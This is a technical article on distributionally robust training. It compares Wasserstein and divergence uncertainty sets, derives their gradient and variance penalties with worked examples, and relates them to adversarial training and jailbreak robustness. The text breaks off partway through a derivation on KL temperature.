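# What distributionally robust training penalises, and whether the choice of uncertainty set determines its safety benefit

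## Robust training and uncertainty sets

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for fitting a statistical model when the data it will be used on may differ from the training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. DRO instead picks the model with the lowest worst-case average error across a set of distributions near that of the training data, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

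Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the population a model serves can differ from the one that supplied its training data, and that malicious people can also manipulate the data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is appealing for safety because it addresses both problems with one formula. Whether the formula protects against either is harder to establish, and may depend on the choice of uncertainty set.

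### Where ordinary training fails

A model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) scores its answer on an example z, with low scores for good answers. For a classifier, z is an input x together with its correct label y. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

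$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, z_i)$$

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives a simple example of a failure that average training accuracy does not reveal. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels in the desert. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs follow this pattern. A classifier that looks only at the background then gets 95% of them right, but it would get only 50% right on a new collection in which half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass.

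Researchers have found that real models also rely on shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, background artefacts, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among them. The resulting loss of accuracy varies. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1% of its accuracy on average after a move between hospitals with different patient populations. In another of the paper's case studies, the average loss was 13.7%, but it was 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the new data.

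The cow example is subpopulation shift, because the new collection holds the same kinds of photograph in different proportions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) contrasts this with domain shift, where the inputs come from a new source. Its example of subpopulation shift is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with very few blond men. Models trained to predict hair colour on it typically learn to use gender as a cue. Its example of domain shift is Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue-slide images with three hospitals in the training data and a fourth in the test data. Differences in staining can mislead the model.

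### The objective

DRO replaces the single training distribution with a set of distributions B and minimises the expected loss under the worst member Q:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in B}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta, z)\right]$$

This is a game in which the order of moves matters. The modeller chooses θ first, and an imaginary adversary who knows θ then picks the distribution in B on which that model does worst. The radius r sets the size of B. When r is zero, B contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, and DRO is just ERM. A larger radius protects against more distributions but usually reduces performance on the original one somewhat.

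DRO protects only against changes that happen after training. Blanchet and colleagues use this point to distinguish it from classical robust statistics, which tries to undo contamination already in the data. Robust statistics therefore leans towards the most favourable explanation of the sample, while DRO leans towards the least favourable. For example, a robust statistician would want to discount a mislabelled training photograph, but a DRO adversary that can reweight the data will give it more weight because its loss is high.

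### Moving points and changing weights

An adversary with a Wasserstein ball can move probability from the training examples to any other inputs, including ones absent from the training data. The amount of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, must stay within a fixed total, where similar inputs are close together. An adversary with a divergence ball can only reweight the existing training examples, and its limit doesn't depend on the distances between them.

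Four training examples are enough to make this exact. Each starts with weight 1/4. Let their losses be 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4. A divergence ball limits how far the new weights q₁, …, qₙ may stray from equality, using a convex function φ that is zero at 1:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(n q_i)\ \le\ r$$

The chi-square divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)², and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1. If the adversary raises the first weight to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.2, the chi-square divergence is 0.12, the KL divergence is about 0.054, and the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.52. This is the highest expected loss possible within a chi-square radius of 0.12. At a chi-square radius of 3, the adversary can put all the weight on the first example, which raises the expected loss to 1.0. A larger radius cannot raise it further.

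The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Every distribution in a chi-square or KL ball around the training data has its support inside the training set. Kuhn and colleagues show that this holds for any divergence whose defining function φ grows faster than linearly. Total variation distance, with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, does not meet this condition, so a total variation ball can include distributions that give some probability to unseen inputs, though authors often exclude these by definition. From here on, "divergence ball" means a set that contains only reweightings of the training data.

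A Wasserstein ball requires a ground cost for moving one data point to another, usually the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest ground cost at which one can be turned into the other. If the adversary moves the first of the four examples by a distance of 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the average movement is 0.1, so the result lies within a ball of radius 0.1 under the 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages distances. The 2-Wasserstein distance, the root of the average squared distance, is 0.2, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the length of the longest move, is 0.4. These versions restrict the adversary quite differently. A 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 also lets the adversary split the weight on an example and move a thousandth of the total weight a distance of 100, whereas an ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius allows no move longer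 than 0.1.

A divergence ball can contain a population with many more blond men, since CelebA has a few to reweight, but it cannot contain the fourth hospital's slides at any radius. A Wasserstein ball can contain those slides in principle, but only if they are close enough to the training slides under the ground cost. A slight change of stain across a whole slide may be a large distance in pixel space.

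### Norms, dual norms and the gradient of the loss

A norm measures the size of a change. If the pixels of a two-pixel image change by 0.03 and 0.04, the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.05, the sum norm (ℓ₁) is 0.07 and the maximum norm (ℓ∞) is 0.04. With a norm as the ground cost, the same change would therefore have a different cost under each of these norms.

How much damage can an edit of a given size do? To a first approximation the answer lies in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel rises. (Training itself uses another gradient, with respect to the parameters.) Let the gradient be (2, −1). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. The most harmful edit of size 0.01 depends on the norm:

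| Norm that limits the edit | Most harmful edit of size 0.01 | Rise in loss | Size of the gradient in the dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | first pixel up 0.01, second down 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 (sum norm) |
| Euclidean (ℓ₂) | along the gradient | about 0.022 | about 2.24 (Euclidean norm) |
| Sum (ℓ₁) | first pixel up 0.01, second unchanged | 0.02 | 2 (maximum norm) |

The last column gives the dual norm, which is the most a linear function can change when its input moves by one unit in the original norm. The maximum norm and the sum norm are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

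Two Wasserstein balls with the same radius but different ground costs can be very different sets. The choice of norm hardly matters with two pixels, but it matters a great deal with 10,000. If the loss gradient is 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels, its sum norm is 100 and its Euclidean norm is 1. An adversary who may change every pixel by 0.01 can then raise the loss by about 1, while one limited to a total change of Euclidean length 0.01 can raise it by only about 0.01.

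### Adversarial training and jailbreaks

The US standards institute's glossary (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a machine learning model misclassify or misbehave at deployment. Adversarial training is the obvious defence. At each step, it changes every training input within a fixed limit ε to maximise the model's loss on that input, then trains the model on the changed inputs.

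$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(\theta,(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\big)$$

The maximum is now inside the average, so each example has its own limit, and a smaller perturbation to one does not allow a larger perturbation to another. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that this problem is equivalent to a DRO problem whose distance behaves like the ∞-Wasserstein distance for inputs and is infinite if any label changes. Adversarial training is thus a strict form of Wasserstein DRO. Divergence sets seem to have no comparable link to adversarial training. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close ties for Wasserstein sets but no strong theoretical connection for divergence sets, as one would expect, since divergence sets cannot produce perturbed inputs.

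For language models, the hostile input of most concern is the jailbreak, which NIST defines as a prompt-based attack by the system's primary user to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as refusals to help with something harmful. Jailbreaks fit the formula above less neatly than altered pixels do, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts and two prompts with the same purpose may share hardly any words. To use a Wasserstein ball, a developer must first decide what counts as a small distance between prompts. A divergence ball doesn't require that decision, but it can only put more weight on jailbreaks already in the training set, and those nobody has collected keep a weight of zero.

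### From the formula to the protection

For small sets, the theory makes a simple claim. The worst-case loss is the mean loss plus a term for sensitivity:

Wasserstein ball: worst-case loss ≈ mean loss + r × typical dual norm of the input gradient

Divergence ball: worst-case loss ≈ mean loss + √r × standard deviation of the loss across examples

The added terms are called the gradient penalty and the variance penalty. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) states the Wasserstein version, where "typical" can mean the plain average of the gradient norms, a power average or the largest norm, depending on the order of the Wasserstein distance. The divergence formula uses the chi-square scaling, and other divergences change the constant in front. For the four examples above, the chi-square formula gives 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, which happens to be exact.

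The safety benefit of robust training depends on three separate questions: what the objective penalises in theory, what penalty the trained network actually receives, and what protection this gives against shifted or hostile inputs. The claim that a model trained with a Wasserstein ball has a small input gradient and so resists attack, for example, treats these as a single question.

Both lines are approximations for a small radius, and their proofs need conditions on the loss. For larger sets, Kuhn and colleagues often have only an upper bound. In the 1-Wasserstein case, the bound replaces the gradient at the training points with the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, which is intractable to compute in general. A modeller who minimises this bound is cautious, possibly much more so than the uncertainty set requires.

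The effect of robust training on a network depends on the algorithm. The maximum over distributions often takes too much computation to find, as *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) acknowledges, so practitioners substitute something easier to compute. Adversarial training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps inside the norm ball and may stop short of the worst point. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which proposes a method for tuning language models to human preferences, replaces the Wasserstein maximum with a gradient penalty, relying on an equivalence that holds as the amount of data grows and the radius shrinks. This method always applies the penalty, but its worst-case guarantee holds only as far as the approximation does. When robust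 training works by reweighting examples, the penalty vanishes if every example has the same loss, because no reweighting then changes the average. A network that fits all its training data almost perfectly is close to that condition.

A guarantee covers only distributions inside the uncertainty set, so protection against inputs outside it has to be measured. For example, rotating a photograph of a cow by ten degrees changes many pixels by far more than a typical ε, although a person still sees the same cow. A good test result does not show that the penalty caused it, because adversarial training also feeds the network inputs that were never in the dataset, and that alone might help. Separating the two effects requires training a comparable network with the penalty but without the new inputs. Language models are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which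 an attack draws a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero, so the figure means little without a count of how many harmless requests the same model refuses, known as over-refusal.

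## A linear classifier under a Wasserstein ball

The gradient penalty, which only approximates the worst-case loss for most models, is exact for a linear classifier under a 1-Wasserstein ball. At any radius, the classifier's worst-case loss equals its mean loss plus a multiple of a norm of the weights.

A linear classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d from an input x with d features and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. The margin m = y⟨w, x⟩ is the score times the true label y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The usual losses depend only on the margin. The logistic loss, L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), falls towards zero as the margin grows and rises almost linearly as the margin becomes very negative. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the largest change in its value per unit change in its input. For the logistic loss, K is 1 because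 the slope lies between −1 and 0 and approaches −1 as the margin becomes very negative.

### The duality formula

The adversary's problem looks hard because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Duality reduces it to a search over one number, λ. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, start from this formula for a p-Wasserstein ball with finite p, where Pₙ is the empirical distribution of the training data:

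$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r^p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\right\}$$

Suppose the adversary can move each training example any distance, but incurs a penalty of λ times the pth power of that distance. Each example then becomes a separate problem, which is to find the point z that maximises the loss minus the penalty. Any distribution inside the ball incurs an average penalty of at most λrᵖ, so adding λrᵖ to the average of these maxima gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ ≥ 0.

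The best Lagrange multiplier on the Wasserstein constraint gives a bound equal to the worst-case loss, which is the harder half of the result to prove. The equality holds if the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of distance. If it grows faster, the worst-case loss is infinite, as with squared error under a 1-Wasserstein ball when the inputs are unbounded.

### The proof for fixed labels

Let p = 1, and let a change of label cost infinitely much, so that the adversary can only move inputs.

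Moving xᵢ by δ changes its margin by yᵢ⟨w, δ⟩. The definition of the dual norm ‖w‖\* bounds this change by ‖w‖\* times the length of δ, so the loss rises by at most K‖w‖\* per unit of distance.

When λ is at least K‖w‖\*, moving an example never raises its loss by more than the penalty of λ times the distance moved. The adversary therefore leaves every example where it is, and the expression in braces equals λr plus the mean loss.

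If λ is less than K‖w‖\*, the adversary can keep moving the input in the direction that reduces the margin by ‖w‖\* per unit of distance. As the margin falls, the steepness of the logistic loss approaches its maximum, K, so each further unit of distance eventually adds almost K‖w‖\* to the loss but only λ to the penalty. The expression in braces is therefore infinite.

The minimum must therefore lie at a price of K‖w‖\* or above. There the expression increases with λ, so the lowest such price is the best one:

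$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(m)]\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(m_i)\;+\;r\,K\,\|w\|_*$$

When the penalty per unit of transport is low, the adversary can increase the penalised loss without limit, but this depends on the loss approaching its steepest slope as the margin falls. Gao and colleagues state this condition as a limit in both directions. The logistic loss fails it because it flattens out at large positive margins, but the proof needs only one direction. Their theorem does not require a convex loss, whereas the version in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) does.

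### Three ground costs, three penalties

Take weights w = (3, 4), the logistic loss and a radius of 0.1. The penalty depends on the norm in the ground cost:

| Ground cost | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Penalty | Most harmful direction when y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ℓ₂) | 5 | 0.5 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 | (−1, −1) |
| Sum (ℓ₁) | 4 | 0.4 | (0, −1) |

The ground cost also affects which classifier training selects. Compare the weights (3, 4) with (0, 5), for which all three penalties are 0.5. If the two fit the training data equally well, a Euclidean cost gives no reason to prefer either. A maximum-norm cost favours (0, 5), because the adversary can change every feature at once and so gains from each feature the model uses. A sum-norm cost favours (3, 4), because the adversary does best by changing only the most influential feature, and spreading the weight reduces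 that feature's influence.

These penalties are much older than Wasserstein DRO. The maximum-norm cost gives the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty in the Lasso, a standard method for producing models that use few features. A 1-Wasserstein ball does not directly give the common penalty on the squared Euclidean norm, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every radius, some multiple of the squared norm yields the same classifier as the Euclidean penalty. So anyone who fits a logistic regression with an ordinary weight penalty is already doing a form of Wasserstein DRO, whether or not they chose the ground cost deliberately.

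### What the worst distribution looks like

The exactness depends on letting the adversary move a small share of the probability weight unrealistically far. Suppose every training example has a margin of 2 under w = (3, 4), so that each loss is about 0.127, and the adversary has a Euclidean budget of 0.1. Moving every example by 0.1 lowers all the margins to 1.5 and raises the mean loss by only 0.07. Moving 1% of the weight by 10 raises it by 0.48, and moving 0.1% by 100 raises it by 0.498. The increase approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are unbounded, moving a vanishing share of the weight ever farther attains the worst case in the limit.

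The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m), behaves differently because its slope is steepest at every margin below 1. If one of n training examples has such a margin, the adversary can obtain the full penalty by moving that whole example a distance of nr, though this is still a long way when n is large.

Real inputs are often bounded. Pixel brightness has a fixed range, so an image with only a few pixels, each with a range of 1, cannot move a distance of 100. With bounded inputs, the norm penalty is in general only an upper bound. *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* (Husain, 2020) gives an example in which this kind of penalty exceeds the true increase even though the inputs are unbounded. The function sin 2t + t has a maximum slope of 3, so the Lipschitz penalty at radius 1 is 3. But the sine term never exceeds 1 and averages zero under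 the reference distribution, a normal distribution centred at zero, so it can raise the average by at most 1. The linear term can also add at most 1, so the true increase is at most 2.

### When labels can change

Gao and colleagues defend fixed labels for tasks such as image classification, where the labels in the dataset are mostly right. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues think the assumption untenable in most applications, and work out what happens if flipping a label has a finite cost c. The worst-case loss becomes

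$$\min_{\lambda\ge K\|w\|_*}\left\{\lambda r+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big[L(m_i),\;L(-m_i)-c\lambda\big]\right\}$$

With the logistic loss, flipping a label raises the loss by exactly the margin, because L(−m) − L(m) = m. When the dual multiplier takes its smallest allowed value, ‖w‖\*, a flip raises the worst-case objective only for examples whose margin divided by ‖w‖\* exceeds c, the distance the Wasserstein metric assigns to a label flip. That ratio is the example's distance from the decision boundary, so if every example lies within c of the boundary, the norm penalty is unchanged.

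The penalty can be much larger when the adversary can also flip labels. Keep w = (3, 4), the Euclidean cost and r = 0.1, and set the transport cost of a flip to 1. Suppose a fifth of the examples are correctly classified and lie 2 units from the boundary, so their margin is 10, while the rest lie within 1 unit. The adversary can use its whole budget to flip the labels of half of that fifth, a tenth of all examples. This raises the mean loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1, twice the norm penalty of 0.5. This set therefore discourages very confident predictions, whereas the fixed-label set does so only by penalising large weights.

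### The first-order result for smooth losses

For models other than linear ones, the exact result gives way to an approximation. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss at zᵢ, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. If the adversary moves zᵢ a distance tᵢ in the best direction, the loss rises by gᵢtᵢ, give or take Htᵢ². Leaving out the squared term, the adversary has to divide a budget of distances among the examples:

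$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i t_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquadt_1^{\,p}+\dots+t_n^{\,p}\;\le\;n\,r^p$$

At p = ∞ the condition is simply that no tᵢ exceeds r. Hölder's inequality solves the problem for every p. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the maximum is r times the q-norm of the gradient sizes, and for p > 1 the adversary reaches it by making tᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). Hence

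$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)]\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i)\;+\;r\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}\;+\;\text{remainder}$$

For p ≥ 2, the mean squared distance is at most r², so the remainder is at most Hr² in absolute value. Splitting the weight on an example doesn't help the adversary, because the same inequalities apply to the pieces.

For p between 1 and 2, the argument needs an extra assumption, because moving a small weight very far can keep the average p-th power of the distance moved small while making the average square huge. Kuhn and colleagues therefore limit how fast the loss can grow over long distances. Their upper bound then has a remainder of order rᵖ, which shrinks more slowly than r² as r goes to zero.

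### What the order p changes

The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how the penalty combines the gradients of different examples. Suppose the same linear classifier, with w = (3, 4), Euclidean cost and r = 0.1, has four training examples, one misclassified with a margin of −2 and three correctly classified with a margin of 2. The size of each example's gradient is the norm of w, which is 5, multiplied by the steepness of the logistic loss at that example's margin. This gives 4.40 for the misclassified example and 0.60 for each of the others.

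| Order p | Exponent q | First-order penalty uses | First-order rise in loss | Exact rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | largest gradient, 4.40 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | root mean square, 2.26 | 0.226 | 0.237 |
| ∞ | 1 | average, 1.55 | 0.155 | 0.169 |

With p = 2, the adversary moves the misclassified example by about 0.19 and the others by about 0.03, whereas with p = ∞ it moves all four by 0.1. A lower order thus concentrates the perturbation on examples where the loss is already steep.

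At p = 1, the largest gradient in the training set understates the true penalty because the loss is steeper at points outside the set. Gao and colleagues prove that this gap closes as the sample grows and the radius shrinks to zero, if the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant and the true distribution has a continuous density over the input space. Under those conditions, some training example eventually falls close to where the loss is steepest, but this isn't guaranteed for a fixed sample.

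At p = ∞ the problem is adversarial training. If a distribution lies within an ∞-Wasserstein distance r of the training data, some transport plan moves no weight farther than r, so all the weight that starts at zᵢ ends inside the ball of radius r around zᵢ. The expected loss therefore cannot exceed the average of the maximum losses over the n balls. The adversary can reach that average by moving each whole example to the worst point in its ball, which is what adversarial training attempts. For the linear classifier, the maximum loss in each ball is L(mᵢ − r‖w‖\*), because the worst perturbation lowers the margin by r‖w‖\*.

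The first-order penalty of adversarial training, the average gradient size, can fall while the worst-case loss rises. Suppose an example has a margin of 2 under w = (3, 4), and the weights are doubled to (6, 8). The example stays 0.4 from the decision boundary, but its margin is now 4, where the logistic loss is much flatter, and the gradient size falls from 0.60 to 0.18. At a radius of 0.5, large enough for an attack to cross the boundary, the first-order formula puts the worst-case loss at 0.43 before the change and 0.11 after it. The true values are 0.97 and 1.31. The formula gives the wrong direction of change because it uses only the loss and its slope at the training point. Deep networks can fail in the same way. The 1-Wasserstein norm penalty avoids this problem because it doubles when the weights double.

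### The assumptions, and what later work relaxes

The first-order result assumes a smooth loss, a small radius, fixed labels (or labels treated as one more continuous coordinate) and inputs that can be perturbed without leaving their domain. Researchers have weakened each of these assumptions, usually by accepting an inequality instead of an equation.

Gao and colleagues relax the smoothness condition to allow a gradient that changes in proportion to the distance raised to a power κ between 0 and 1, as long as p is at least 1 + κ. The remainder is then of order r^(1+κ). The relaxed condition still excludes a loss with kinks, such as that of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

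For larger radii, Kuhn and colleagues give an upper bound for any whole-number order p, with terms for higher derivatives. At p = 2, the bound is the mean loss, plus r times the root-mean-square gradient, plus r²/2 times the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. It holds at every radius, but may be very loose because the last term depends on the sharpest curvature anywhere in the input space. Husain obtains an exact penalty at any radius for integral probability metrics, a family of distances that includes 1-Wasserstein and total variation, if the data space is compact. The penalty is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, so it may be no easier to compute than the worst case.

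Kernel methods apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, and they keep the exact norm penalty if the Wasserstein ball lies in the transformed space. If the ball lies in the original input space, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the same penalty, with a suitably enlarged radius, gives an upper bound for most common kernels.

The result for neural networks is only an upper bound. With fixed labels, its penalty is r times the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the product, over all layers, of the norm of the weight matrix and the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. This product can be far too large. If one layer multiplies feature A by 10 and feature B by 0.1, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave both features unchanged, but the product of their norms is 100. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is not a practical alternative, because it is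 NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### How the radius should shrink with more data

If the only worry is that a finite sample misrepresents the population, the radius should shrink as the sample size n grows. How fast it should shrink depends on whether the ball must contain the true distribution. For the ball to contain it with high probability, the radius must be of order n^(−1/max(2, d)), where d is the dimension of the data. With 100 dimensions, halving the radius would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data.

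The ball can be useful without containing the true distribution. Blanchet and co-authors require only that it contain some distribution for which a model that is optimal under the true distribution is also optimal. They find that a radius of order 1/√n is enough as the sample size n goes to infinity, so halving the radius takes four times the data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove finite-sample guarantees for linear models at about the same rate.

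*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extends this to general losses for p between 1 and 2, under conditions on the data and the class of models. If the radius is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability every model in the class has a true loss of at most its worst-case loss plus a term of order 1/n. The constants are rarely known, and Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

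All these rates assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The shift caused by a move to another hospital or a deliberate attack does not shrink as the developer collects more examples, so a radius meant to cover it has to stay fixed. Gao cites separate work on domain shift and adversarial learning that treats the radius this way. Cross-validation on ordinary held-out data cannot be used to choose such a radius, because none of the held-out examples have shifted. With a fixed radius, more data also does not shrink the remainder in the first-order formula.

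## Reweighting the training data within a divergence ball

A divergence ball reweights the training examples without changing the inputs, so its penalty depends on the spread of the losses and not on their gradients. For a chi-square ball of radius r, the worst-case expected loss is exactly the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses, up to the radius at which some example's weight reaches zero.

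### The chi-square worst case

Let ℓ̄ be the mean of the n losses and s their standard deviation, and write each new weight as qᵢ = (1 + uᵢ)/n. The weights sum to 1, so the uᵢ average zero. With φ(t) = (t − 1)², the average of the uᵢ² can be at most r. Because the uᵢ average zero, subtracting ℓ̄ from every loss leaves the adversary's gain unchanged, and so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i\;=\;\bar\ell+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{r\,s^2}$$

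The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: an average of products is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The two sides are equal when each uᵢ is proportional to that example's distance from the mean loss, which gives the worst-case weights:

$$q_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\sqrt{r}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

For four examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.405 and the standard deviation is 0.636. At r = 0.04 the penalty is √0.04 × 0.636 = 0.127, so the worst-case loss is 0.627. The adversary raises the weight of the last example from 0.25 to 0.336 and lowers the others to 0.219, 0.219 and 0.226.

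Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give this derivation in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. They show that the formula is exact only if no weight is negative, which requires √r times the gap between the mean and the lowest loss to be at most s. In the example, this holds up to r = 2.53, where the first two weights reach zero. Beyond that radius, the formula gives only an upper bound. At r = 4 it gives 1.77, although no reweighting can push the expected loss above 1.6. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that the formula overestimates the rise in loss by at most r times the range of the losses.

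Although the DRO objective penalises spread, it doesn't reward a model for doing worse on its easy examples as long as every weight is positive, because the worst case is a weighted average in which a lower loss on any example helps. If a modeller drops the adversary and minimises the mean plus √r standard deviations directly, the weights in the gradient can become negative at a large radius, and training will then raise the loss on easy examples to reduce the spread. The direct penalty is also harder to minimise. Duchi and Namkoong show that even for a loss as simple as |θ − x|, with x spread evenly over five whole numbers, the standard deviation has several local minima as θ varies. The DRO objective is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, so it is convex in θ whenever the loss is.

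### Other divergences

Any smooth φ looks like a parabola near 1. The weights' average is fixed, so a linear term in φ has no effect, and for small changes φ(t) behaves like ½φ″(1)(t − 1)². A ball of radius r is therefore nearly a chi-square ball of radius 2r/φ″(1), and the worst case becomes

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\;\approx\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2r\,s^2}{\varphi''(1)}}$$

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove this for every φ with three derivatives near 1 when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For chi-square, φ″(1) is 2. For KL it is 1, so a KL ball needs half the radius to give the same penalty. The next table applies three divergences to the four losses, with radii that make the first-order penalty 0.127 each time:

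| Divergence | φ(t) | φ″(1) | Radius | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 2 | 0.04 | 0.627 |
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.632 |
| Reverse KL | −2 log t + 2t − 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.636 |

At a small radius, then, choosing KL over chi-square amounts to choosing a different unit for the radius. The remaining gap comes from the shape of the loss distribution. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, who wanted to know how far a simulated quantity such as a customer's waiting time could be off if the model behind it were slightly wrong, worked out the next term for KL:

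$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\;=\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r\,s^2}+\frac{r}{3}\,\frac{\kappa_3}{s^2}+O(r^{3/2})$$

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is positive when a few losses are far above the rest, as in the example. The extra term there is 0.005, which accounts for the difference between the first two rows.

The chi-square and KL divergences differ more at larger radii. To reweight the cow and camel photographs so that only half have the usual background, down from 95%, the adversary needs a chi-square radius of 4.26 or a KL radius of 0.83, a ratio of about five instead of two.

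The standard deviation appears only because these divergences are smooth, as *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes. The function that defines total variation has a kink at 1. If the adversary may only reweight the data, a small total variation radius r lets it move a fraction r of the weight from the lowest loss to the highest, so the penalty is r times the range of the losses. For the four losses, the penalty at r = 0.04 is 0.06, and the two middle losses don't affect it.

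### KL and the temperature

The KL worst case has a convenient form. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning*, start from a dual formula that holds for divergences in general:

$$\min_{\tau\ge 0,\ \lambda}\left\{\tau r+\lambda+\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\lambda}{\tau}\right)\right\},\qquad \varphi^*(a)=\max_{t\ge 0}\,\{at-\varphi(t)\}$$

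The multiplier τ is the price of divergence, and λ keeps the weights summing to 1. For KL, φ\*(a) = eᵃ − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = τ log of the average of e^(ℓᵢ/τ), and substituting this back leaves a search over τ alone:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau r+\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)\right\}$$

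The second term is a log-sum-exp, and τ is usually called the temperature. The worst-case weights are proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/τ). They are nearly equal at a high temperature and concentrate on the highest losses as it falls. Unlike the chi-square weights, they stay above zero at any positive temperature. This weighting can shift a language model's training towards the jailbreak prompts it handles worst.

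Many modellers fix the temperature and drop the search. Expanding the log-sum-exp for large τ gives

$$\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)\;=\;\bar\ell+\frac{s^2}{2\tau}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\right)$$

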